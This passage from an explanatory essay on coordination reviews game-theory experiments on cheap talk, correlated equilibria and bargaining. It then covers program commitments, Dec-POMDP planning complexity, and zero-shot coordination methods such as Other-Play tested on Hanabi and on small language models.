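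Some open-weight models also did very badly in battle of the sexes, with Gemma 4 e4B scoring −0.88. Sinishaw and colleagues group this with the previous result and suggest that copies tend to duplicate each other's choice, but in this game both players want to make the same choice. It seems more likely that each copy chose its own favorite, so the same rule led them to different choices. A shared rule that produces different actions lets the two callers in Lewis's example succeed, but it makes the players fail here.

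### Teams of copies

In the study's remaining games, two teams of two or three copies faced each other, and the payoffs depended only on how many members of each team chose each action. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two hosted models out of these games because running them would have cost too much. The team results therefore cover only the 11 small open-weight models, and we don't know how the best pair players would have done.

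With two actions to choose from, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B led in most types of game, although Gemma 4 e4B had been unremarkable in pairs. In threshold games, which reward both teams only if each has enough members choosing a particular action, every model scored above zero, and the best score was 0.59. In games that rewarded the teams for dividing their members between the actions in similar proportions, the two leading models scored only 0.13, and most of the others scored below zero.

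Scores fell sharply when the games had a third action. The same two models kept a clearly positive score only in threshold games, at 0.24 and 0.21, and most of the other models scored between −0.07 and −0.26 in nearly every type of game. A score of zero represents the worst symmetric equilibrium, so teams with negative scores did somewhat worse than that, though they remained far from the worst possible outcome. Each team game ran only eight or nine times.

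Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that the number of combinations explains the lower scores. Three copies can divide themselves among two actions in four ways, and among three actions in ten ways, so two such teams with three actions face a ten-by-ten table. But the largest two-player games also had ten-by-ten tables, and scores were about as good as in smaller ones, so table size probably isn't the whole explanation. In a two-player game, a copy chooses an entire row by itself and has to predict only its partner. On a team of three, the row also depends on two teammates, so each copy has to predict them before it can tell what its own action will do.

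## What do talk and binding agreements add?

Players who can't communicate have to rely on whatever stands out to all of them. If they can talk, one can tell the others what she plans to do. Messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs are called cheap talk. They can help if the listener has reason to believe them, which depends on the payoffs in the game.

### Three games with and without talk

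Suppose Row can radio Column before the two drivers meet, and she says that she will keep left. If he believes her, he keeps left, and then she does best to keep left too. He has reason to believe her, because if she planned to keep right, she would not want him to expect her on the left. Her message is self-committing, which means that the sender wants to act on it whenever she expects the listener to believe it. It is also self-signaling, which means that she wants him to believe it only when it is true.

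One message is therefore enough in the driving game. It gives both drivers the expectation that they couldn't reach by replicating each other's reasoning. Their agreement is self-enforcing, since each wants to keep it if the other does, so they don't need a court. But talk doesn't remove any of the game's equilibria. If Column ignores the radio, Row has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if her words mean nothing, Column has no reason to listen. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, notes that these "babbling" equilibria exist even when the players' interests are identical. The message works only if the drivers share a language and expect each other to take it at face value.

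In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is not self-committing, because if Column believes Row's promise and cooperates, Row gets 4 by defecting and only 3 by keeping it. An enforceable contract can change this by fining a defector an amount f. Defecting then gives 4 − f against a cooperator and 1 − f against a defector, while cooperating gives 3 and 0, so any fine above 1 makes cooperating the best response to both.

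*Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (Aumann, 1990) uses a game that falls between these two. It resembles the stag hunt, except that a player who chooses the safe action gets slightly more if the other player takes the risk.

| Aumann's game | Column: Risky | Column: Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Risky** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Row: Safe** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both playing Risky is an equilibrium, and so is both playing Safe. Row prefers Risky only if she is more than 7/8 sure that Column will play it. If she promises to play Risky and he believes her, she does best to keep the promise, because she gets 9 instead of 8. The promise is therefore self-committing. But it isn't self-signaling, because even if she plans to play Safe, she wants Column to play Risky so that she gets 8 instead of 7.

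| Game | Silence | Cheap talk | Enforced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving game | The payoffs don't favor either side | One believable message is enough | Adds nothing to the message |
| Aumann's game | Risky pays more if both choose it, but Safe risk-dominates | Theorists disagree | Both can safely play Risky |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | Both still defect | Both cooperate |

### Can a promise carry information if everyone would make it?

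Suppose Row promises Column that she will play Risky. She would say this if she meant it, but also if she planned to play Safe and hoped to get 8. Column therefore learns nothing from the promise, and he plays Safe unless he was already more than 7/8 sure that she would play Risky. Aumann concluded that an agreement to play Risky "conveys no information about what the players will do". Each player would want to keep the agreement if they expected the other to, but making it doesn't give either of them that expectation.

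The economist Joseph Farrell had replied in 1988, before Aumann's chapter appeared in print. He thought the argument compelling if a player decides what to do before choosing her message, but much less clear if she speaks first. A player who has not yet decided can reason that if Column believes her promise, he will play Risky, and she should then play Risky too. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, considers both views internally consistent, because each is correct if the players expect it to be.

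Charness tested them on students in Barcelona. In each of ten rounds, the experimenters paired players anonymously within groups of six and had one member of each pair send a written message saying which action she intended to take. Each player earned 90 points if both played Risky and 70 if both played Safe. If only one played Safe, she earned 80 and the other player earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version of the game. The version with 0 is Aumann's game with every payoff multiplied by ten.

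| Payoff for playing Risky alone | Confidence needed to play Risky | Both Risky in silence | Both Risky when the sender spoke, then acted | Both Risky when the sender acted, then spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 21% | 84% | – |
| 10 | 86% | 13% | 88% | 38% |
| 0 | 88% | 17% | 86% | – |

When the sender spoke before acting, 95 percent of messages promised Risky, and senders kept 94 percent of those promises. The messages were therefore informative, even though a sender had a reason to promise Risky whatever she planned.

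These students probably did not cooperate simply because they felt bound by what they had written, since a written promise by itself had little force when the sender could gain by breaking it. Charness had others exchange the same kind of message before a prisoner's dilemma. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 cases but kept the promise only 7 times, and their partners cooperated in response only 6 times.

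The order of speaking and acting mattered, as Farrell had suggested. When senders had to record their action before writing the message, 82 percent still promised Risky, but only 57 percent of those promises were true. Two of the six groups played Risky almost throughout, two soon switched to Safe, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. With so few groups, these results don't differ significantly from those under silence on the most conservative test, but they do differ significantly from the results when the sender spoke first. A rational receiver sees only the message in either case, so it is hard to see why the order should matter. Charness suggests that acting first makes the sender's motive to mislead more obvious.

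Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, explain the success of these messages with level-k reasoning. They assume that players tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying. A level-0 sender picks an action at random and announces it honestly, so a level-1 receiver believes the message and plays the best response to the announced action. A level-2 sender expects this response. In Aumann's game, she gets 9 by announcing Risky and playing it, 8 by announcing Risky but playing Safe, and 7 by announcing Safe and playing it, so she announces Risky and plays it.

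Without messages, players at every level above 0 would choose Safe, since it averages 7.5 against a random partner and Risky averages 4.5. A level-1 sender still plays Safe, and says so, because she thinks her partner isn't listening. The theory fits the high rate of success when senders spoke before acting. But the calculation is the same when the sender acts first, so it doesn't explain why promises became less reliable in that case.

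### When both players speak

An experiment with two-way messages gave Aumann's argument more support. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had students in Manchester announce their intentions to each other simultaneously by computer before choosing. In both games below, players earned 1,000 points each if both played Risky, and a player who played Risky alone earned nothing.

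| | Safe pays 800 whatever the partner does | Safe pays 900 if the partner plays Risky and 700 if not |
|---|---|---|
| Both Risky in silence | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both Risky with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Agreements on Risky that both players kept | 137 of 148 | 32 of 130 |

A player who plans to play Safe has no reason to mislead her partner in the game on the left, but she gains 200 points by doing so in the game on the right. Players promised Risky about equally often in both games. When both players had promised it in the game on the right, each kept the promise about half the time, so both kept it only about a quarter of the time. A player needed to be 87.5 percent sure that her partner would play Risky to prefer it herself, so she did better to play Safe even after an agreement.

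This seems to contradict the Barcelona results. The payoffs can't explain the difference, because when Charness ran the second Manchester game again with one-way written messages, both players chose Risky in 101 of 120 cases. The difference may come from having two speakers, from using a computer instead of paper, or from what students at the two universities expected of each other. Charness doesn't claim to know which. Evidently, the incentive Aumann identified can ruin an agreement but doesn't always do so.

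Believable messages don't guarantee the best outcome either. In a third game, Clark and colleagues set the reward for Safe at 900 points if the partner also played Safe and 700 if the partner played Risky, so neither player could gain by misleading the other. Players kept most of their agreements, but fewer than half of their announcements were for Risky. They settled on Safe, using talk to secure 900 points instead of trying for 1,000.

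Whether one or both players should speak depends on the problem. The first row of the next table covers the last 11 of 22 rounds in Cooper, DeJong and colleagues' *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), which used the payoffs of the first Manchester game. The second row comes from their earlier *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (1989).

| | Silence | One player speaks | Both speak once | Both speak three times |
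|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: both choose Risky | 0% | 53% | 90% | – |
| Battle of the sexes: players match | 41% | 95% | 55% | 63% |

In the stag hunt, both players need reassurance, but a single message reassures only the listener, because the speaker still has to trust that her partner believed her. In battle of the sexes, the players need to decide whose favorite film to choose. If only one may speak, she announces her own favorite and the other goes along. If they speak at the same time, they often announce different films and are no better off.

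Crawford describes a model by Farrell that shows how much simultaneous talk can help players coordinate. In each round, both players randomize between announcing Action and Romance. If the announcements match, they see that film. If not, they try again, and when no rounds remain they play the mixed equilibrium, worth 2/3 to each. In the version of the game used earlier, let v be each player's expected payoff when the announcements differ, whether from another round or from the mixed equilibrium. If each player announces their own favorite with probability p, Row expects 2(1 − p) + pv from announcing Action and p + (1 − p)v from announcing Romance. She is willing to randomize only if these are equal, so p = (2 − v)/(3 − 2v). Each player then expects (2 − v²)/(3 − 2v).

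When the value of waiting, v, is 2/3, one round of talk raises each player's expected payoff to 14/15, or about 0.93. A second round raises it to about 0.996, but more rounds never take it above 1, which is what a player gets by always giving in. As the value of waiting approaches 1, a player loses less by holding out when the partner does too, and can still get 2 if the partner gives in. Both players therefore hold out more often, so further rounds add little.

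### Messages in larger groups

In a group of nine, a player's promise has to convince eight others. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, added messages to the weakest-link game, in which effort had nearly always collapsed in silent groups of this size. Before each of eight rounds, every player sent a number from 1 to 7 to indicate her planned effort. The screen then showed how many players had sent each number, without names. After choosing their efforts, players learned only the group's minimum and their own payoff.

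| | Silent groups | Groups with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link game: most players ended at effort 7 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median game: most players ended at effort 7 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Aumann's problem arises in the weakest-link game, where a player never loses if others raise their effort, so she may want to announce an effort of 7 whatever she plans. The problem is milder in the game whose payoffs depend on the group's median effort, because a player who plans an effort of 4 would lose money if her message pulled the median up to 7. Most messages in both games were still honest.

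Talk made no measurable difference to first-round choices in the weakest-link game. About 80 percent of players chose 7 with or without it. Of those who announced 7 in the first round, 86 percent chose it. If nine players each keep such a promise independently with that probability, the chance that all nine do is only about 26 percent. Talk helped in later rounds. After a low minimum, players in a silent group expect another, but a group that can talk can announce 7 again and may recover.

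Success required only five of the nine players to choose 7, which doesn't ensure a high minimum, so earnings are a useful check. Over the eight rounds, players in the weakest-link game averaged about $7.60 with messages and $4.44 without. Each player would have earned $10.40 if everyone had always chosen 7, or $5.60 if everyone had always chosen 1. Groups without messages therefore earned less on average than they would have by always choosing the lowest effort. But the lowest-earning group, at $3.90 per player, could send messages. When messages stop predicting what people do, players who still believe them choose high efforts and earn less as a result.

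### A signal that recommends

Players can also coordinate on a signal that neither of them sends. Suppose the husband and wife in battle of the sexes can both see a traffic light from their separate offices. When they leave work, the light is equally likely to be green or red, and they understand green to mean the action film and red the romance. If the light is green and each expects the other to follow it, Row gets 2 by going to the action film and Column gets 1, while either would get 0 by going to the romance alone. If the light is red, their payoffs from following it are swapped. Each therefore wants to follow the signal if the other does, and each expects a payoff of ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5.

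With the light, both players expect more than twice the 2/3 they would expect in the mixed equilibrium, and more than any amount of simultaneous talk would give them in Farrell's model. The light helps because it makes their random choices agree. In the mixed equilibrium they randomize independently, so they often fail to coordinate.

This is a correlated equilibrium, a concept Aumann introduced in 1974. A device draws a combination of actions at random, with known probabilities, and recommends to each player her part in it. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no player, having seen her recommendation, can gain by doing something else while the others follow theirs. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 1994) similarly defines a self-enforcing outcome as one that nobody has an incentive to leave when someone recommends it. The light cannot punish anyone, and each player still decides whether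 to obey it.

Private recommendations can achieve more than a light that everyone sees. Suppose two drivers reach a crossroads. If both wait, each gets 6. If only one goes, she gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both go, they crash and get 0. With a public light that lets each driver go half the time, each averages 4.5. Suppose instead that a device picks one of the three crash-free outcomes at random, with equal probability, and tells each driver only her own part. A driver told to go knows that the other will wait, so she gets 7 by going and 6 by waiting. A driver told to wait thinks the other is equally likely to wait or go, so she averages 4 by waiting and 3.5 by going. Both therefore obey, and each expects (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5. If the device announced both recommendations, a driver who learned that both should wait would go instead.

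A signal can't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player told to cooperate gains 1 by defecting, whatever she infers from the signal about her partner. Even in games where a signal could work, people don't always follow it. In an experiment by van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio that Crawford reviews, players received a public suggestion about which equilibrium to play. When three equilibria were equally good and fair, 98 percent followed a suggestion to play one of them, whereas only 40 percent coordinated without a suggestion. When the suggested equilibrium was inefficient, only 17 to 25 percent coordinated on it, and when it favored one player, only 16 percent did.

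### What a contract settles

A binding agreement goes further than a signal because it replaces the players' separate choices of action. Once the couple have signed an enforceable contract to see the action film, Row no longer has to predict what Column will do. In Aumann's game, a contract to play Risky removes the danger of playing it alone. The players still have to choose which contract to sign. This is easy in Aumann's game, where both want the same one, but harder for the couple, who each prefer a different film.

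We can apply Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains, to the couple. A contract may specify a lottery between the two films, so the couple can achieve any pair of expected payoffs that adds up to 3 and gives each player at least 1. If they fall back on the mixed equilibrium when they disagree, the solution maximizes (x − 2/3)(3 − x − 2/3), where x is Row's expected payoff. The maximum is at x = 1.5, so they toss a fair coin, which gives the same result as the traffic light.

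Enforcement ensures that the players keep their bargain, but the terms depend on what each could do without an agreement, even though neither ends up using that fallback. Suppose an invitation from a friend guarantees Row a payoff of 1 if she and Column don't agree. The solution then gives her 5/3, through a lottery that picks the action film two times out of three.

Nash's formula gives one answer, but it assumes that the players accept his requirements. His program of modeling negotiation as a noncooperative game shows the choice that this assumption leaves out. Suppose Row and Column each write down a demand for part of $90, and a court enforces both demands if they total no more than $90. As in Schelling's question about $100, every way of dividing the whole sum is an equilibrium. The court would enforce any of these divisions, but Row and Column must separately choose demands that fit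 the same one.

In 1953, Nash dealt with this by making the players slightly unsure how much money there is. Let h be the probability that their demands are compatible, which falls as the total demanded rises. When Row asks for one more dollar, she gains that dollar with probability h but increases the risk of losing her whole demand, x. At her best demand, these effects balance, so x times the rate at which h falls equals h. The same is true of Column's demand, y, so x and y are equal. As the uncertainty shrinks, both demands approach $45. Whoever asks for more has more to lose if the demands are incompatible, and so has more reason to ask for less. If the players' payoffs aren't proportional to dollars, the same procedure leads to Nash's general solution.

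Like global games, this argument uses a small uncertainty to select one equilibrium from many. It helps only if the players reason that way, and they may instead disagree about what a good agreement is. In the earlier example where Column is wary of risk, Nash's solution gives Row $60 and Column $30. If Row follows it and demands $60, but Column believes in equal shares and demands $45, their demands total $105 and they get nothing.

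The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* raises this possibility for AI systems from separate developers. Each system might have learned a reasonable rule for deciding which bargains to accept, but the rules could conflict. Agreeing on a common rule would be another bargaining problem, because each possible rule would favor one of the systems. According to the article, sufficiently reasonable systems might settle the matter by discussing it, but there is no guarantee that training will produce such systems.

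One player can end the bargaining by committing first. If Row buys a nonrefundable ticket to the action film and Column sees her do it, he does best to join her, so she gets 2. But Column would like to commit first to the romance. If both buy tickets before learning what the other has done, they end up in separate cinemas and get nothing.

### Programs as commitments

Computer programs offer a way to make commitments without a court. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds with $10,000 each to give away. Both value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units, but doesn't care about the other town's streets. If both give to their own towns, each gets 30,000 units; if both give to fight global warming, each gets 40,000. But if only one gives to its own town, it gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000,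 so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

If each fund lets an open-source program decide, each program can read the other's code before choosing. Cooperation is then an equilibrium if both funds use the program described earlier, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Such a program would be hard to use in practice, because each fund's software is likely to contain code for its own causes. Even an extra blank line in one of them would make both programs defect, so the designers would need to agree on the entire text in advance.

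A less fragile program would respond to what the other program does instead of how its code is written. It could simulate the other program to see whether it cooperates, but if both programs do this, each waits for the other's result and neither finishes. Some researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will. Oesterheld proposed a simpler remedy in 2019, called εGroundedFairBot. With a small probability ε, say 1 percent, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the resulting action.

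When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations lasts about 100 steps on average. It ends when a simulated program cooperates without running a simulation, and each earlier program in the chain then copies that cooperation. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Suppose Row's program cooperates with probability c against εGroundedFairBot, which then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, Row's expected payoff is 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c. When ε is 1 percent, this rises from 1.03 if her program always defects to 3 if it always cooperates.

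The two programs no longer need identical text. A version with ε at 1 percent cooperates with a version at 2 percent. But the designers still have to choose their programs, and if each submits one that always defects, neither gains by changing alone. Exact-match programs can also enforce unequal bargains. Two such programs could let Row defect in one game out of ten while Column always cooperates, so that Row averages 3.1 and Column 2.7. Each program defects against anything but its intended partner, so a designer who switched programs would get at most 1. If Row's designer submits the program for this bargain and Column's designer submits the one for equal shares, neither program is the other's intended partner, and both defect.

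## If one designer programs every agent, does the problem disappear?

In the last example, two designers each had to submit a program without knowing what the other would submit. If one designer wrote both programs, she could compare every possible pair, choose the best and install each program in its agent. One might therefore object that agents with a common goal need separate strategies only because nobody has planned for all of them at once.

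In simple games the problem does disappear. A designer can program both cars to keep left, or tell one of the two callers to call and the other to wait. No agent would do better by departing from her plan, because the best outcome of a common-payoff game is always an equilibrium. The agents also don't have to guess which equilibrium the others will play. But agents in different places observe different things, and in larger problems the best plan may be too hard to find.

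### One plan, separate information

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, the economists who pointed out that the best outcome is an equilibrium, developed team theory for this situation. They defined a team as a group whose members have the same payoffs but different information. The best action for each member depends on what the members will observe, so the designer gives each one a decision rule rather than a fixed action. The rule specifies an action for everything that member might observe, and the designer looks for the best combination of rules.

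Suppose two robots have to push a heavy box out of a room that has a north door and a south door. Only one door is unlocked, and it is equally likely to be either. The box moves only if both robots push the same way, and they have time for one attempt. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. Each robot has a sensor that correctly identifies the unlocked door 80 percent of the time. The two sensors err independently, and the robots can't communicate.

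If both robots follow their sensors, they succeed when both sensors are right, which happens 64 percent of the time (0.8² = 0.64). If both always push north, they succeed 50 percent of the time. If one follows its sensor and the other always pushes north, they succeed only when the north door is unlocked and that sensor is right, which happens 40 percent of the time. The best plan is therefore for both to follow their sensors.

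A single controller that moved both robots using one sensor's reading would succeed 80 percent of the time. The robots do worse because their readings differ in 32 percent of cases, and they then push in opposite directions. A radio link that let one robot send its reading to the other would close the gap, so it would be worth up to 0.16 to the team. Calculating the value of better communication is one of the main uses of team theory.

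If the sensors are right only 70 percent of the time, following them gives 0.7² = 0.49, slightly less than the 0.5 from always pushing north. The best plan then ignores both sensors, even though either one would be useful to a single controller, because a robot that acts on its own reading is harder for its partner to match. Always pushing south would be just as good, but one designer can break the tie by picking a door for both robots.

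The designer can still miss the best plan if she improves one program at a time. Suppose the sensors are right 80 percent of the time and both robots always push north at first. Reprogramming one robot to follow its sensor lowers the success rate from 50 to 40 percent, so she would reject that change. Reprogramming both to follow their sensors raises the rate to 64 percent, but she has to change them together, just as two players who both play Low in Hi-Lo gain only if both switch.

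### Planning over many steps

Most teams act more than once, and AI researchers usually describe their problem as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) introduce the model with two robots that push a box together. They point out that robots may have to act without consulting each other because talking takes time they could spend pushing. The table applies the model's elements to the box and the two doors.

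| Element | Two robots and a box |
|---|---|
| Agents | The two robots |
| States | Which door is unlocked and where the box is |
| Actions | Push north or push south, for each robot |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each new state is, given the current state and both actions |
| Observations and their probabilities | What each robot's sensor may read, and how likely each reading is |
| Reward | One number for the whole team, which depends on the state and both actions |
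| Horizon | The number of steps |

A robot's strategy must specify an action for every sequence of readings it might have seen so far. With two possible readings and two actions at every step, the number of strategies grows very quickly:

| Steps | Sequences one robot may have to act on | Strategies for one robot | Joint plans for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 64 | 4,096 |
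| 3 | 14 | 16,384 | About 268 million |
| 5 | 62 | About 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | About 2.1 × 10³⁷ |

Bernstein and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the difficulty in general, even if it doesn't check every plan. For two or more agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states, deciding whether some joint plan earns at least a given reward is NEXP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, which grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. In the worst case, the time needed is probably doubly exponential. Planning for a single agent with incomplete information is PSPACE-complete, so it most likely requires exponential time but not more. If the agent can observe the state, polynomial time is enough.

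Their proof shows where the difficulty comes from, using a large square grid that must be covered with tiles of several types, subject to rules about which types may lie side by side. Each agent sees one of two randomly chosen squares and names a tile for it without knowing the other agent's square. The team loses a point if the two tiles break a rule, for example if they don't fit together on neighboring squares or if the agents name different tiles for the same square. If the agents could compare squares, they would need only two tiles that suit each other. Since they can't, they avoid every loss only if the designer has worked out a correct tiling of the whole grid in advance. The grid can be enormous even when the problem takes few steps to describe, since forty coin flips are enough to pick two squares from a grid of more than a million.

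The theorem is about the hardest cases. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) lists easier ones, such as when agents together observe the whole state and no agent's actions affect what the others observe or how their parts of the task develop. That problem is still hard (NP-complete), but it takes only polynomial time when the agents share a single goal and all actions have equal costs. Designers can also settle for a very good plan. In the card game Hanabi, one method for agents built to play together averages 24.61 points out of 25, according to *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025).

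### Agents from separate training runs

Designers commonly find such plans by self-play, in which a learning algorithm controls all the agents during training and adjusts their strategies to raise their joint score. These plans work well as long as the agents keep the partners they trained with. But companies won't generally let one designer program all their cars, and even one designer may train her agents in separate runs.

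Self-play provides no basis for choosing between equally good plans. In the driving game, a training run ends with both cars on the left or both on the right, at random. Cars from the same run pass each other safely, but cars from two different runs collide half the time. Researchers measure this loss with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs. Let J(a, b) be the expected score when run a supplies the first agent and run b the second. The self-play score of run a is J(a, a), while the cross-play score of the two runs is ½[J(a, b) + J(b, a)].

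The same training method produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. Treutlein and colleagues explain the contrast using Nash's result that the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter if separate runs learn different optimal strategies.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its usual form in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Several designers know that their agents will have to work together, but they can't agree on strategies beforehand or see one another's agents. They may agree only on a general training method. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of finding a method whose agents play well together at their first meeting.

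Their main example is the lever game mentioned earlier, in which two agents earn a reward only if they pull the same one of ten levers. If all ten pay 1 and nothing distinguishes them, two strangers can expect only 1/10, by the same 1/m limit as in any matching game with identical options. Now reduce the reward for one lever to 0.9. Suppose each agent pulls one of the nine better levers with total probability p, divided equally among them, and the odd lever otherwise. Their expected reward is

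p²/9 + 0.9(1 − p)²

When p is 1, this is 1/9, or about 0.11. When p is 0, it is 0.9, the highest value. Making one lever worse lets strangers earn nine times as much, because they can now tell it apart from the rest. Its reward could fall almost to 0.11 before they would do better by choosing at random among the other nine.

Agents trained by self-play will never settle on the odd lever if training finds the best plan, since pulling any of the other nine together scores 1. The odd lever is the right choice only if the partner's designer has reasoned the same way. With a partner that self-play has taught to pull one of the nine, the odd lever scores nothing, while a random guess among the nine scores 1/9 on average. The designers still have to coordinate on a method, but they can reuse it in many games instead of needing a separate convention for each one.

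### Averaging over symmetries

Hu and colleagues propose Other-Play, a method that changes what the algorithm maximizes. A symmetry of a game is a way of relabeling its actions, states and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, swapping any two of the nine better levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the odd lever is not. Self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest score, while Other-Play looks for the pair with the highest average score when a randomly chosen symmetry relabels one partner's strategy.

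Under the plan "both pull lever 1", a random relabeling makes the partner equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the plan scores 1/9. The plan "both pull the odd lever" stays the same under every relabeling and scores 0.9. Other-Play therefore selects it, without using the levers' names or positions. In a larger game, the designer applies the method by giving each agent its own random relabeling in every training game.

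Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on two-player Hanabi. Players try to build five stacks of cards, one per color, from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can give a hint by pointing out all of a partner's cards of one color or one rank. Agents trained by self-play attach hidden meanings to these hints. One agent hinted a particular color to mean "discard your first card", but a partner from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Since the five colors are interchangeable, Other-Play shuffles them separately for each agent, so a convention that depends on a particular color no longer helps.

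The base algorithm was the best available for Hanabi at the time. For some agents, Hu and colleagues added an exercise in which the agent predicts whether each card is playable. They trained 12 agents with every method, using four network designs, and these were the average scores:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Base algorithm | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Base algorithm with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
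| Base algorithm with prediction exercise | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Base algorithm with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are nearly identical, so a designer who tested her agents only with their training partners would not have noticed a difference. Other-Play greatly improved cross-play, but so did the prediction exercise by itself, which does not involve symmetry. Hu and colleagues suggest that the exercise encourages agents to rely on what the hints literally establish.

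They also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an agent trained by self-play. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Three mistakes end the game, which happened in 45 percent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 percent with the self-play agent. These results are preliminary and come from only 40 games, but when the agents were compared on the same decks, the Other-Play agent won 15 of 20 comparisons and tied two.

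### When the method has several answers

With the base algorithm, Other-Play still left a gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play. Some of its agents developed conventions that still work when the colors are shuffled. One agent, for example, gave a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card". Treutlein and colleagues argue that the gap may come from the method itself, because several incompatible plans can tie for the best Other-Play score.

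They show this with a game that has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the agents get 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. Nothing distinguishes the levers at first, so the agents choose at random and match half the time. If they fail to match, they choose at random again. If they match, they can sensibly either both repeat the lever they pulled or both switch to the other one. Either rule guarantees a match in the second round if both agents follow it, and neither rule depends on how the levers are labeled.

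The first round is worth 0 on average. If both agents follow the same rule, the second round is worth 1 after a match and 0 otherwise, for a total of ½. If one repeats and the other switches, they always fail in the second round after a match in the first, and the total is −½.

| Expected total reward | Partner repeats | Partner switches |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent repeats** | ½ | −½ |
| **Agent switches** | −½ | ½ |

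This is the driving game with different numbers. Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 agents on it with Other-Play, and the two rules turned up about equally often. Two designers can therefore agree on the method, carry it out perfectly and still produce agents that follow different rules. Pairs of their agents would average about 0, no better than if they had learned nothing from the first round.

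One remedy is to add a tie-breaking rule. A designer trains many agents, scores each candidate plan with a fixed formula, and keeps the plan with the highest score. Designers who use the same formula tend to keep compatible plans, and in experiments with up to 32 candidates per designer, the agents did nearly as well as theory allows. Treutlein and colleagues prove that the method is optimal for the problem as they had formalized it, but conclude that they had formalized the wrong problem, because zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without conventions such as a shared arbitrary formula. If someone could get all the designers to adopt the formula, they could probably also have told them to repeat a lever that worked.

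They suggest letting designers share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds. They admit the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. For example, a general preference for simplicity might count as an idea, and it would favor repeating over switching.

### Creating a convention by playing again

The second round of that game is easier than the first because the agents have a history. The economists Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller analyzed this route to coordination in 1990. Their players have identical interests and repeat the game but have no shared names for the options, so at first every option looks alike. After one round, some options stand out because somebody chose them. Once the players happen to match, they can treat the successful choice as a precedent and repeat it.

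A failure can be just as informative. If two players pull different levers out of three identical ones, exactly one lever is left that neither pulled, so both can choose it and be sure to match in the second round. With two levers, a failure leaves no such lever, and each player can only choose at random again. Players therefore coordinate sooner on average with three levers than with two, although they are less likely to match in the first round.

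| Identical levers | Chance of a match in round 1 | Best choice after a failure | Chance of a match by round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Either lever, at random | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | The lever neither player pulled | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | One of the two pulled, or one of the two not pulled | 62.5% if both use the same rule |
| 10 | 10% | One of the two pulled, at random | 55% |

If two players choosing among ten levers fail to match in the first round, they can limit their next choices to the two levers they pulled. Players who choose randomly between those two until they match have a 94 percent chance of matching within the first five rounds. If they chose randomly among all ten every round, the chance would be 41 percent.

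The players' earlier choices don't always point to a single best rule. If they pull two different levers out of four in the first round, choosing between those two next is as good as choosing between the other two. But if each player follows a different one of these rules, they can't match in the second round. Repetition also means going through early failures. That is acceptable when the players are choosing a lever and will meet a hundred times, but two cars approaching each other at speed may crash the first time they fail to coordinate.

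Players might also coordinate within a single round by watching each other. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes agents that observe what their partner is attending to and use this to pick the same card. Like a lever's history, a partner's gaze distinguishes one option from otherwise identical ones.

### Different versions of the same task

All these methods assume that the task is common knowledge. Designers who train agents in simulators must therefore all use identical simulators, and each must know that the others do. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Each agent sees its own slightly inaccurate version of the task, much as players in a global game see payoffs with a private error. The paper gives the example of rescue robots from different manufacturers, whose sensors and software represent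 the same earthquake zone differently.

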